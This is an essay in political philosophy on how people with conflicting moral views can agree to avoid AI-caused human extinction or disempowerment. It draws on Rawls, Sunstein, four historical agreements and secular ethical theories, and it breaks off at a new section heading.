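# Agreement on Avoiding AI Catastrophe Without Agreement on Why

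## How people can agree without sharing reasons

Many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, and many people outside the field, believe that advanced AI could kill everyone or leave humans with no say over their own future. People with very different moral and religious views want to prevent this. Political philosophers and lawyers have long studied agreements of this kind, in which people accept the same conclusion but would reject each other's reasons for it. Every large society depends on such agreements, since citizens who disagree about God and the good life still need common rules. The two accounts most relevant to AI are American political philosopher John Rawls's account of overlapping consensus, in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), and American legal scholar Cass Sunstein's account of incompletely theorized agreements, in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994).

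Suppose three people sign a statement that we should avoid human extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI. The first is a total utilitarian, who thinks the best outcome is the one with the greatest total wellbeing. He signs because extinction would prevent an immense number of good future lives. The second is a religious believer, who signs because she believes human life is a gift from God that no engineer has the right to risk. The third is a parent, who signs because her children would die. She holds a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist regardless, so people who never exist lose nothing.

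The parent, the believer and the utilitarian have all signed the same sentence, but each thinks the other two are at least partly mistaken about why it is true. The parent gives no weight to the people who would never be born, though the utilitarian counts them as a loss. The believer thinks adding up wellbeing is the wrong way to value a human being. The utilitarian sees no special worth in being human, since happiness in a machine, if machines can have it, would count just as much.

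The sentence joins two outcomes. Human extinction is the death of all human beings, whether or not AI systems remain. Permanent disempowerment is humanity's irreversible loss of the ability to shape its own future. Extinction would include disempowerment, but humanity could also be disempowered while billions of people live long and comfortable lives under AI systems that they can no longer overrule, correct or replace.

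Extinction is also easier to recognize than disempowerment, because either some people are alive or none are. Disempowerment comes by degrees, and nobody living through it could be certain that it was permanent. Whether it has happened also depends on who counts as "humanity". If a small group used obedient AI systems to rule everyone else permanently, some people would still be shaping the future, but nearly everyone would have no say in it. The three signatories also don't dread the two outcomes equally. The parent may think a comfortable life without power is far better for her children than death, and the utilitarian may care little who governs as long as wellbeing stays high.

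### Rawls and the overlapping consensus

Rawls was writing about constitutional democracies, where people with irreconcilable outlooks live under one set of institutions. He called these outlooks comprehensive doctrines. A comprehensive doctrine is a religious, philosophical or moral view about what is valuable in life and what sort of person to be, and it guides much of a person's conduct. Catholicism, utilitarianism and Kant's ethics of autonomy are examples. Free institutions let these doctrines multiply, and Rawls thought only the oppressive use of state power could hold a whole society to one of them. So nobody can justify common institutions to everyone by starting from a single doctrine, even a true one.

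Rawls proposed to start from ideas that the citizens of a democracy already partly share, such as that society ought to be a fair system of cooperation between free and equal people. A philosopher can develop these ideas into a "political conception of justice", meaning principles for a society's main political, social and economic institutions rather than for the whole of life. An overlapping consensus exists when people with opposing doctrines each endorse that conception as morally right for reasons within their own doctrine. Rawls compared the shared principles to theorems that one can reach from different premises. His model case has three groups. The first belongs to a religion whose account of faith leads to toleration, and the second holds a liberal philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's. The third has no complete system of values, but its members find that the political values are reason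 enough and normally outweigh whatever competes with them.

Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while it serves that side's interests. His example is a treaty between two rival states. Prudent negotiators draft it so that neither state gains by breaking it, but each state remains ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions change. Toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century was also a modus vivendi. Both held that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy, so toleration would have ended if either faith had become dominant. People belong to an overlapping consensus if they would keep to its principles even after their own group had grown strong enough to ignore the others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains the distinction with a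 phrase from his later work, "stability for the right reasons". Two opposing armies of equal strength can produce a stable peace, but Rawls was not interested in that kind of stability.

The objection to truces applies unevenly to AI. Hardly anyone gains from extinction, however powerful they become, so self-interest alone gives nearly everyone a lasting reason to avoid it, an advantage that religious toleration never had. Self-interest is a less reliable reason to support the measures that might prevent extinction, because a state or company with a lead in AI may profit from pressing on while its rivals hold back. A truce over disempowerment is harder still to sustain, because a group that expects to control the most capable systems could see everyone else's loss of power as its own victory.

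Rawls also doubted whether the holders of every doctrine could join. Classical utilitarians worried him because their theory doesn't rule out suppressing some people's liberties to maximize total welfare. He hoped they would revise or reinterpret it. A utilitarian who agrees to the aim of avoiding AI catastrophe raises a similar doubt. Her support depends on her forecast that a future with humans will hold more wellbeing than one without them, and she could change that forecast.

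Rawls described how a truce can nevertheless grow into a firmer agreement. After the Reformation, people accepted toleration reluctantly, because the alternative was endless civil war. But most of them did not derive all their political views from their religious doctrines. This "slippage", as Rawls called it, left them free to value their institutions because they settled basic rights once and for all, gave citizens a way to reason together in public, and encouraged habits of fairness and compromise. If people later noticed a conflict between their doctrine and the political principles, they might well adjust the doctrine. Years of successful cooperation also built trust, and Rawls suggested that people find it hard to believe in the damnation of those with whom they have long cooperated on fair terms.

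In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the book that grew out of this work, he added a stage in between, called a constitutional consensus. Citizens at this stage accept certain political rights and democratic procedures, such as the right to vote and the rules of elections, as principles that bind everyone. They do not yet share an idea of society or of the citizen that would explain those principles, and they still disagree about much of what else justice requires. The consensus deepens as rival groups have to argue for their policies before people who do not share their doctrine, and so develop reasons that others could accept. It widens as citizens discover that procedures alone leave too many basic questions open. It becomes an overlapping consensus only after these changes, and the whole process takes generations.

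### From one democracy to the whole world

Rawls developed these ideas for a society with a democratic tradition. In 1987 he left relations between states to a later extension of the theory, and he accepted Kant's view that a world state would be either an oppressive autocracy or a scene of constant civil strife. He made that extension in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), arguing for non-intervention, respect for human rights, assistance to struggling countries, and considerable tolerance toward decent societies that are not liberal (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). But he never extended the theory to everyone. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he wrote that political liberalism does not engage people who reject constitutional democracy and want to embody the whole truth in politics. An agreement to prevent AI catastrophe would have to engage some of them, since powerful AI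 does not come only from liberal democracies.

Rawls's theory relies on several conditions that are missing at the international scale. The world has no common political culture as rich as that of a single democracy, so there are fewer partly shared ideas to build on. International agreement starts from treaties between rivals, which Rawls used as an example of an unstable arrangement. There is also less time, because AI capabilities change within months, whereas the truce he described had centuries to develop into something more stable.

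More people can agree on a single aim than on a scheme of institutions, because the aim requires much less of their worldviews. A theocrat and a libertarian can both oppose extinction without agreeing on a constitution. But a single aim doesn't include a ranking of values, as a political conception of justice in Rawls's liberal sense does. Such a conception gives basic liberties priority over the general good, so citizens know roughly which should yield when the two conflict. People who share the aim may still disagree about how much liberty, wealth or medical progress to give up for it.

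Rawls added that agreement on principles is "worthless" unless people also agree on how to weigh evidence when they apply them. For this he relied on common sense and on the findings of science "when these are not controversial". That condition is particularly hard to meet for AI, because the scientists who build and study AI systems disagree about the probability that a given system will lead to catastrophe. Two people can therefore share the aim of avoiding catastrophe and still disagree about whether a particular system threatens it. Rawls did not expect political principles to settle every grave question of this sort, and he listed the use of nuclear weapons among the matters that would remain in ordinary political dispute.

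Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, asked in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* which values AI systems should follow when people disagree about morality. He considered a global overlapping consensus as one answer. His leading candidate was human rights, whose best-known statement is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. Some people endorse such rights because they think life is sacred, others because they see a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights have a good record of reducing harm. He also looked at published codes of AI ethics. A review of 84 of them had found convergence on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but wide disagreement about what the principles meant and how to carry them out. Gabriel concluded that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI "may be premature". A real one would have to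 include cultures that had little part in writing the codes, give concrete guidance across many situations, and keep people's support once they had seen the principles at work. Avoiding catastrophe is a narrower goal than agreeing on a full set of values for AI, which makes it easier to include those cultures but not to give concrete guidance.

### Sunstein and the incompletely theorized agreement

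Sunstein started with judges, who sit in groups, disagree about first principles and have to decide many cases quickly. He argued that they can do this because they seldom need a complete theory, meaning a general account of what is right and every step from it to the verdict. An agreement is incompletely theorized when the people who make it leave out part of that theory. He distinguished three kinds, depending on which part is missing.

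In a general agreement, people accept an abstract principle and leave its applications open. They may agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, or favour racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. After communism, constitution-makers in Eastern Europe adopted many abstract provisions this way, and sharp disputes over their meaning followed. American legislators have often been able to create a large regulatory agency only by settling on words such as "feasible", "reasonable" or "a margin of safety". People who took no part in the agreement then have to decide what the words require.

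In a mid-level agreement, people share a principle that lies between theory and particular cases, but they need not agree on which theory justifies it or how it applies to each case. In Sunstein's example, many people think that government may not restrict speech unless it can show a clear and present danger. Some think so on utilitarian grounds, because open debate has good consequences, and others on Kantian grounds, out of respect for persons. They also disagree about whether the principle lets the government regulate, for instance, a particular speech by members of the Ku Klux Klan.

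Sunstein was most interested in agreements on particulars, where people accept an outcome, or a low-level rule that produces it, without agreeing on a theory to justify it. In his example, people may agree that the law should protect endangered species because they feel an obligation to nature itself, because those species help keep ecosystems stable, or because an obscure plant may one day yield a medicine. Sunstein admitted that "low-level" is a relative term, like "big" or "old". Protecting endangered species is a specific rule compared with a philosophy of nature, but it can look very general to an engineer whose dam would flood a habitat.

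His fullest illustration is the United States Sentencing Commission, as described by Stephen Breyer, one of its members. The seven commissioners had to write guidelines for criminal punishment. Some people urged them to rank crimes by what offenders deserved, but the commissioners disagreed with one another about the ranking. Others wanted penalties set by their deterrent effect, but no evidence linked small differences in sentences to crime prevention. The commissioners dropped both theories and based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had imposed in the past, giving reasons when they departed from those averages.

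Sunstein gave seven arguments for leaving out deeper reasons, and several apply readily to AI. People who will never agree on a theory can still agree on what to do. They also show one another respect when they avoid attacking deep convictions unnecessarily. In 1994, when the American constitutional right to abortion still stood, a judge could vote to uphold it because of precedent, without telling its opponents that they were wrong about the fetus. A single theory of a large field such as free speech tends to be too crude to account for all the values at stake. And officials have limited time and ability, so requiring a full theory might keep them from deciding at all.

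The remaining arguments depend on there being other cases, past or future. When judges keep grand theory out of their rulings, Sunstein wrote, the losers "lose a decision, but not the world". Their theory survives and may prevail next time. Leaving reasons unstated also allows moral views to change, as American courts' views of sex discrimination have, and it suits a legal system in which later rulings treat earlier ones as fixed points. These arguments fit a reporting rule for AI companies, or a pause of fixed length, since someone can reopen the decision if it proves mistaken. They fail for choices that could lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment, because the losers may well have no later chance to prevail and there is no body of earlier cases to reason from.

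Sunstein acknowledged that agreement does not make a result good. Everyone could agree on the meaning of a rule that forbade anyone under twenty to work, and the rule would still be foolish and unjust. The Sentencing Commission, by relying on past averages, may have carried past prejudice into its guidelines. He also conceded that some cases cannot be decided without a good deal of theory, and that others cannot be decided well without it, so he asked judges for a presumption against high theory rather than a ban on it. He thought even this presumption did not apply to democratic politics, and he credited appeals to high principle with a large part in the Civil War, the New Deal and the women's movement.

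In a qualification that bears directly on AI, he wrote that caution about general theory is appropriate, at least when several theories can lead in the same direction. The utilitarian, the believer and the parent can leave their reasons unspoken as long as those reasons support the same act, but once the reasons support different acts, staying silent about them no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

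### Where the two accounts part

Sunstein himself said he was most interested in people who disagree about general principles but can still agree on individual cases, while Rawls was more interested in people who disagree about cases but can still agree on abstractions. The two approaches lead to nearly opposite advice. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) described how people who get stuck on an abstraction move to something more particular. A follower of Rawls would instead look for a political principle they could all share and reason from it to particular cases.

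The gap between Sunstein and Rawls is narrower than this suggests. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) argues that agreements on abstract formulations such as freedom of speech make it possible to write a constitution, and agreements on particular doctrines and practices make it possible to live under one. Sunstein and Rawls were also partly answering different questions. Sunstein classified agreements by what people leave unsaid, and Rawls by why people keep them, so one agreement can fit both descriptions. Neighbours who protect a wetland for three different moral reasons have a small-scale overlapping consensus that is also incompletely theorized. If they protect it only because each fears a lawsuit from the others, their agreement is still incompletely theorized, but it is a truce rather than an overlapping consensus.

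In Sunstein's scheme, "avoid AI catastrophe" is a general agreement, much closer to "murder is wrong" or "a margin of safety" than to a verdict. It leaves most decisions about what it requires to regulators, judges, treaty negotiators and the safety staff of AI companies, few of whom helped frame the aim. They will have to decide how small a risk is small enough, whether "avoid" means no matter what must be given up, and whether a future with flourishing AI systems but no people would be a catastrophe at all. These questions can't be answered from the wording, and the three signatories would answer them differently.

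Someone who wants more guidance can look for agreement on something more specific. A mid-level principle might be that no company should release a system that its own staff cannot shut off. A particular agreement might be that one company must delay one model until outside testers have examined it. The utilitarian, the believer and the parent could accept either without discussing God or future generations. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas have proposed using Sunstein's idea in AI policy. More specific agreements are clearer but cover fewer cases, so a company can obey the order to delay one model without learning how to handle the next.

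Two tests follow for any agreement on AI catastrophe. The first, from Rawls, is whether each party has its own reason to agree, strong enough that it would keep the agreement even if it could safely ignore the other parties. The second, which draws on both men, is whether the parties can still work out from the agreement what to do in a hard case. An agreement can pass one test and fail the other. Nearly everyone has their own reason to condemn murder, but their agreement on that has never settled the argument over abortion. The reverse can happen with a detailed arms treaty between enemies, when both governments know exactly what it requires but either would leave as soon as the treaty stopped serving its interests.

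## How earlier agreements of this kind held up

People who would have rejected each other's reasons have made several agreements since 1945, and some of these are old enough to have been tested by hard cases. This section compares four: a declaration of rights, a set of sentencing rules, a refusal to overturn a court precedent, and a limit on laboratory research.

### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

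The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in Paris on 10 December 1948. No member state voted against it, according to Humanium's *Universal Declaration of Human Rights, 1948*, though South Africa, Saudi Arabia and the Soviet bloc abstained. Most of its thirty articles are general agreements in Sunstein's sense. Article 9, for example, forbids "arbitrary" arrest without defining "arbitrary".

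While diplomats worked on the text, UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, looked for a philosophical basis for it. Its first director-general, the biologist Julian Huxley, hoped the agency would foster a single world culture with its own philosophy. In March and April 1947 his staff sent 150 to 170 questionnaires on the principles of human rights to thinkers, politicians and institutions. About sixty replied, including Mahatma Gandhi and the composer Arnold Schoenberg, according to the anthropologist Mark Goodale in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018).

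In his introduction to the selection of replies that UNESCO published in 1949, the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled someone's astonishment that defenders of mutually hostile ideologies could endorse one list of rights. They answered that "we agree about the rights, but on condition that no one asks us why". The American philosopher Joshua Cohen, in *Minimalism About Human Rights*, thinks this makes sense if such a list is meant to guide action, since people can use it without sharing a view of the world. Maritain still thought the reasons mattered. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (1996), in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, quotes him as saying that his own way of justifying rights was the only one with a firm foundation in truth, though Maritain knew that the people he agreed with were just as certain about theirs.

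The remark is much better known than the survey, which found less agreement than people later supposed. From the late 1990s, some scholars cited the survey as proof that every culture already held the Declaration's principles. Goodale's *Letters to the Contrary*, which collects the replies from the archives, including 22 that UNESCO had not published, finds that claim implausible. The largest group of replies proposed Marxist, socialist or trade-union programmes instead of human rights. Three members of UNESCO's expert committee, including its chair, the historian E. H. Carr, wrote essays that *Letters to the Contrary* describes as deeply critical and even dismissive of the project. Morris Ernst, a co-founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, declined to answer because he thought the era of general resolutions about liberty was over.

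The survey also had little effect on the text. UNESCO's report reached the Commission on Human Rights, which was drafting the Declaration, in December 1947. Most of the commissioners had apparently never heard of the survey, and the Commission voted 8 to 4 not to distribute the report to member states or use it in drafting. *Codifying the human right to science* (Schabas, 2023) calls UNESCO's contribution to the Declaration insignificant.

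The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights worked from a list of 48 articles by the UN Secretariat, which appears in the United Nations' *Drafting Committee on an International Bill of Rights, 1st session* (1947). The Canadian lawyer John Humphrey had compiled it largely from national constitutions and from proposals by governments and private groups. The list therefore recorded what states already promised their citizens, without their reasons for promising it.

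When states disagreed over the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the drafters could often find wording that each side could read in its own way. The Secretariat's outline let everyone own personal property but left each state's law to decide who could own factories and other businesses. The final Article 17 gives everyone the right to own property "alone as well as in association with others", which covers both shareholders and members of collective farms. The outline also made an exception to the right to life for people convicted of capital crimes. The final Article 3 neither includes that exception nor bans executions, so governments with and without the death penalty can both invoke it.

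The drafters had more trouble with enforcement. They discussed letting individuals petition the UN, creating an international court of human rights, and expelling states that persistently violated rights. Some members objected strongly to many of these proposals, and the drafters approved none of them. States finished writing binding treaties only in 1966, and the treaties took effect in 1976.

Cohen argued that an agreement on human rights can leave out its foundations and still have substantial content, and he pointed to the Declaration's rights to education, work and political participation. He was replying to the Canadian writer Michael Ignatieff, who argued that human rights can win universal assent only as a short list of protections, chiefly against killing, torture and other physical cruelty. Cohen also thought the parties needed a shared idea to argue from. He proposed membership,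 which requires a political society to give due consideration to the interests of everyone it rules. A Kantian and a Muslim jurist could each accept this idea for their own reasons, then use it to argue about whether a particular right belongs on the list of human rights.

Disputes over application began at once and have continued. Saudi Arabia had objected to the right to change one's religion and to equal rights in marriage. Delegates who supported a right to science disagreed about whether it protected scientists' freedom or committed science to good purposes. The Soviet Union tried and failed to write "progressive" aims into the text. In the 1990s the Singaporean diplomat Bilahari Kausikan argued that the extent of people's rights depends on their history. Aryeh Neier, a founder of Human Rights Watch, conceded that cultures interpret rights differently but dismissed this appeal to "Asian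 values" as a sophisticated excuse for authoritarian rule.

The Declaration nevertheless outlasted these quarrels. *View of the Past in UDHR* (De Baets, 2026) reports that most of the drafters expected their work to have a lasting influence, and the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* credits the Declaration with an authority they could not have foreseen. *Rereading the UDHR* (Hoover) treats rights as contentious political claims that people use to demand change, so disputes about them are to be expected. On this view, the Declaration gave governments and their critics a common language for their disputes but rarely settled them.

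### What Taylor thinks a lasting agreement needs

Taylor presented his paper at a workshop in Bangkok in 1996, during the debate over Asian values. By an "unforced consensus" he meant something like Rawls's overlapping consensus, but between whole civilizations. He did not assume that people would express the shared norms as human rights, because the Western idea of rights combines a legal form with a philosophy that puts the individual and individual consent first.

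Stating a norm as a legal right can change the outcome of a case. Every society condemns killing in at least some circumstances. Someone who speaks of "a right to life" adds that the protection belongs to the person it protects, who can help to enforce it and can, in principle, give it up. John Locke had to call some rights "inalienable" to rule out giving them up. A believer who sees life as a gift from God may condemn murder as firmly as a liberal does but deny that anyone can waive the protection, so the two will disagree about assisted dying.

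Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, thought Western rights law endangered community, and he apparently objected to the philosophy behind it too. Taylor suggested considering the law and the philosophy separately. A country might adopt the legal protections on a different philosophical basis, or it might find the Western view of human life less threatening under a different kind of law. He suspected that both would have to change. The Carnegie Council's *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996) reported Taylor's example of Buddhism, whose reverence for life supports human dignity from a very different starting point.

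In the version published in 1999, he argued that agreement on norms alone is a first stage, and remains fragile until each side understands what moves the other. People have to keep interpreting the norms as new cases arise, and they do this badly if they cannot see why the norms matter to others. Agreement also weakens when one group finds another's spiritual outlook ridiculous, because the first group loses the will to agree and the second becomes resentful. So a liberal would have to learn why reverence for life inspires a Buddhist, and not treat Buddhism as a roundabout route to liberal conclusions. The Buddhist would have to learn what liberals admire in individual consent. Neither would need to convert, though each might borrow from the other, as Martin Luther King did when he took up Gandhi's nonviolence, which had roots in the Indian ideal of *ahimsa*, or non-harm.

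This advice runs against Maritain's remark and Sunstein's caution, since both favour leaving the reasons undiscussed. The two approaches may suit different stages, since silence about reasons makes an agreement easier to reach and understanding them helps the parties apply it. If the utilitarian from the earlier example knows that the believer objects to gambling with human life at any odds, he will not waste months offering her better odds. But King's borrowing shows only that ideas can cross cultures, not that agreements last longer when the parties understand each other. The Declaration has lasted with rather little of that understanding.

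Taylor's approach has practical problems too. The political scientist Donald Emmerson objected in Bangkok that authoritarian states allow little of the open discussion that an unforced consensus would require. Taylor also advised activists not to present a reform such as gender equality as a radical break with a culture's past, because doing so could provoke a fundamentalist backlash, but this caution can leave women waiting longer for the reform.

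### The Sentencing Commission

Members of the US Sentencing Commission could not agree on the purpose of punishment, but they reached a much more specific agreement to use average past sentences as their baseline. One commissioner, Paul Robinson, voted against the guidelines because he favoured sentences based on desert and thought past averages were no substitute for a principle. Under the guidelines, which took effect in November 1987, judges scored the offence and the offender's criminal record, looked up the matching range of months in a table, and had to stay within it except in unusual cases.

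This method was difficult to apply to drug crime from the start. In 1986 Congress had set minimum sentences that treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine. The Commission based its drug guidelines on that ratio rather than on past sentences. Most crack defendants were Black, and the ratio contributed to large racial differences in prison terms. In 1995 the Commission proposed treating the two forms of the drug equally, but Congress rejected the proposal and didn't lower the ratio until 2010, when it set it at 18 to 1. The commissioners' agreement to follow past practice gave them little help, because Congress had overturned that practice. They had no shared account of punishment from which to argue that a sentence was too long.

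In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the guidelines violated the right to a jury trial because judges were deciding facts that raised the sentence. This objection was unrelated to the purpose of punishment. A second majority made the guidelines advisory rather than binding, in an opinion by Stephen Breyer, the former commissioner, who was by then a justice. Federal judges still calculate the recommended range, but they also weigh the purposes that Congress listed in 1984, including just punishment, deterrence and rehabilitation, and they may choose a sentence outside the range. Hundreds of judges therefore now settle the disagreement about purpose, which the seven commissioners had set aside, in each case they sentence.

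### The agreement not to overrule *Roe v. Wade*

In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the US Supreme Court recognized a constitutional right to abortion. Sunstein used the refusal to overrule it as an example in 1994 and 2007 because judges could refuse for different reasons. Some thought *Roe* was right. Others doubted it but thought a court should follow its precedents, or feared that a reversal would look like surrender to political pressure. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), five justices kept the core of *Roe*. Three of them wrote a joint opinion that relied heavily on precedent and admitted that some of them found abortion morally offensive.

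Chief Justice John Roberts later gave an unusually pure example of the same reasoning. In 2016 he voted in the minority to uphold a Texas law that restricted abortion clinics. In 2020 he voted to strike down a nearly identical Louisiana law. He still thought the 2016 decision was wrong, but he followed it because it had become a precedent.

Three new justices joined the court between 2017 and 2020, and the agreement lost its majority. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), five of the nine justices voted to overrule *Roe* and *Casey*. The case concerned a Mississippi law that banned most abortions after 15 weeks of pregnancy. Roberts proposed to uphold the law without overruling *Roe* entirely, but no other justice joined him.

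The politics looked like the end of a modus vivendi, with one side breaking the truce as soon as it was strong enough, but this describes the court less well. None of the five justices who overruled *Roe* had been party to the agreement. Clarence Thomas had dissented in 1992, and the other four had not yet joined the court. The five who kept *Roe* in 1992 never voted to overrule it, and all had retired by 2018. The agreement ended because its members left and their successors did not share any of their reasons strongly enough. Precedent could persuade a judge who thought *Roe* was doubtful, but not one who thought it was disastrously wrong. *Roe*'s opponents outside the court had never agreed to anything, and they won after 49 years. Sunstein had seen the losers' hope of winning later as a merit of modest rulings.

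### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The first child conceived by in vitro fertilization was born in England in 1978, when Britain had no law on what scientists could do with human embryos outside the body. In 1984, a government committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed letting licensed researchers keep embryos alive for no more than 14 days after fertilization. At about day 15, an embryo develops the primitive streak, a band of cells that marks out the axis of the future body. An embryo can seldom split into twins after that stage, so some people consider it the start of an individual life.

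Others proposed similar limits for different reasons. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days, when the nervous system begins to form. Several medical bodies preferred the end of implantation, when the embryo has attached to the womb. Warnock's committee accepted that development is continuous and that no stage is more important than another, but it wanted a precise limit to calm public anxiety. Three of its sixteen members opposed all research on embryos.

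The result was an agreement on a low-level rule that people could support while disagreeing about what an embryo is. A supporter might think that moral status begins with individuality or with the capacity to feel, or might value even the earliest embryo but accept some research for the sake of medicine. Catholic opponents rejected the research itself, so for them the limit was at most a lesser evil. They came close to winning a ban in 1985, when the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 to give preliminary approval to a bill against such research, but the bill ran out of time. In 1990, after a long campaign by scientists, the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow the research. Parliament wrote the 14-day limit into law that year and created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, to license laboratories. Australia, Canada, Spain and Sweden later passed similar limits, while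 China and India adopted them through guidelines.

For decades the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab restricted scientists very little, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. Then in 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and stopped to stay within the limit. Researchers began asking for a longer limit, since many miscarriages and birth defects originate in the third and fourth weeks, which are very hard to study in the womb. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research took longer culture off its list of prohibited work and called for public discussion about when to allow it. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and the British regulator backed the same limit in 2024, though only Parliament can change the British law.

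The proposal divides the people who supported the 14-day limit. Those who care about the capacity to feel can accept 28 days, because an embryo at that age has nothing like a working brain, but those who care about individuality have no obvious reason to accept even 16. Opponents who warned from the start that any limit would move can now cite the proposal as evidence.

Scientists can now study similar questions without exceeding the limit, by using stem cells to build structures that closely resemble early embryos. These structures do not come from fertilization, so there is no natural day to start counting from.

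### What the survivors share

The Declaration and the 14-day limit have lasted better than the other two agreements, although the limit may soon change. Sharp lines cannot explain the difference, because the 14-day limit has one but the Declaration has very few, and the sentencing table was full of them. A sharp line does make people with different theories less likely to end up disagreeing about what a rule means, since anyone can tell that 15 is more than 14. But it does this by measuring something easy to count, and technology can make that measure stop tracking what people originally cared about, as the stem-cell structures show.

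Having an institution to interpret an agreement does not explain why it survives either. Britain's regulator has probably helped the 14-day limit by giving scientists a place to bring new questions and the public some assurance that someone is checking. But the Declaration has lasted without a comparable body, and the Commission on Human Rights said in 1947 that it had no power to act on complaints. *Roe* had the most powerful interpreter, the Supreme Court, and the Court overruled it.

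The four cases best fit the explanation that an agreement holds when it demands little of its parties. A government could vote for the Declaration without risking any penalty, and embryologists could accept a limit they had no means of reaching. But *Roe* required its opponents to tolerate what many of them considered the killing of children, and the guidelines decided how many years people spent in prison. The 14-day limit came under serious pressure within months of first constraining researchers. If the pattern holds, people will find it easiest to agree on a limit for AI before anyone can profit by crossing it. The number who sign then will be weak evidence of how many would obey once a company had a system that broke the limit and was worth billions.

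The evidence for this pattern is thin. Sunstein chose two of the cases as illustrations, and the other two are famous, so agreements that failed early and quietly are missing. Three of the four began in the United States or Britain. A common factor is also easy to find once the outcomes are known, and every case has other possible explanations. For example, *Roe* might still stand if a different president had filled the three vacancies.

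All four agreements could also survive being broken, but an agreement to avoid extinction has to work every time. Governments have violated the Declaration many times, and a laboratory that kept an embryo for 15 days would have caused a scandal without ending the rule.

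## What secular moral theories say against human extinction

Some philosophers think different moral views already lead to the same conclusion about extinction, so people who hold them can agree without bargaining. In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral Agreement on Saving the World*, Theron Pummer argued that consequentialists, deontologists and virtue ethicists should all think it very important to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that eliminates every intelligent being on Earth. Consequentialists judge acts by how good their outcomes are, deontologists by duties and rights, and virtue ethicists by the character the acts express.

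Pummer argued that if future people matter as much as present ones, extinction could mean the loss of trillions upon trillions of good lives. Preventing it would arguably be the most important task in the world even if each of those lives counted for only 0.001% as much as a life today. Even if future people count for nothing, people alive now have a great deal to lose. Deontologists and virtue ethicists think other things matter besides outcomes, but few think outcomes don't matter at all. Pummer even tried to include egoists, who care only about their own good. He thought a believable account of a person's good has to include a meaningful life, which depends partly on other people.

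When readers objected, Pummer narrowed the claim, saying he had meant that reducing the risk is very important, not that it matters most. He said he cared about sentient life rather than humanity as such, and he had in mind an event that would quickly wipe out all sentient life on Earth. Most warnings about AI don't describe such an event. An AI system could kill every human and leave other animals alive, and some people think AI systems could themselves become sentient. Pummer also limited his claim to "minimally plausible" moral views and assumed that future lives would mostly be good, which excludes many of the people most likely to disagree.

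Gavin Leech's *Existential risk as common cause* (2018) gives a simpler argument. Suppose someone thinks only art makes life worth living. Extinction would destroy all art and prevent any more from being made, so this person has a reason to oppose extinction. The same reasoning works for justice, friendship, knowledge or almost anything else that people value for its own sake. Leech borrowed a list of more than a hundred candidates, including abundance, wisdom, envy and punctuality. He was 70% confident in the argument.

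Leech also listed the people who could ignore it. Some are practical sceptics, who are almost certain that nobody can affect the risk or who refuse to base moral decisions on probabilities. Others think their duties to family and neighbours outweigh any number of distant strangers, care only about themselves, or believe nothing has moral value. Leech put Kantians, Aristotelians and some religious believers among those who think morality requires acting well rather than producing as much good as possible. He also exempted people who think a certain amount of good is enough, who think life is bad on balance, or who worry more about a future of enormous suffering than about extinction.

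The list is long because Leech was asking who must prioritize reducing the risk over other good causes. Far fewer of these people would be content with extinction. Someone who puts her own family first, for example, does not want an AI system to kill her family.

*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) divides extinction into two parts, which helps clarify what each theory objects to. "Going extinct" is the process by which people die out, and "being extinct" is the condition afterwards, when there are none. Nearly everyone condemns a process that involves suffering or early death against people's will. They disagree about whether the absence of people is a further loss. Suppose everyone freely decided not to have children, and the last generation lived long, comfortable lives. No one would be killed, so anyone who still objects must be objecting to the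 absence of people.

### Total utilitarianism

For total utilitarians, creating a new happy life adds to the sum of wellbeing just as making an existing person happier does. The British philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated what this means for extinction by comparing three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because humanity could recover from the first war. He expected most people to think the reverse.

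The size of that difference depends on how many people might otherwise live. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that the future could hold 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length, more than a million for each of the roughly eight billion people alive now. If those lives were good, the deaths of everyone alive would be a tiny fraction of the total loss, so a total utilitarian would see little difference between humanity ending in a massacre and ending by choice. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick accepted this. He saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy, but he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

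Owen Clifton describes two common objections. Many people think we have reason to make existing people happy but not to create new happy people. They also think it would be terrible to lose a utopia but not a dystopia, even though a dystopia with enough inhabitants could contain more total happiness than a small utopia.

Utilitarianism opposes extinction only if the future would be good on balance. Parfit hoped it would be, but he wrote only that our descendants "might" make it very good, as Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. Animals' welfare counts too, so a utilitarian who expected humans to farm more and more of them could conclude that extinction would be better.

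### Person-affecting views

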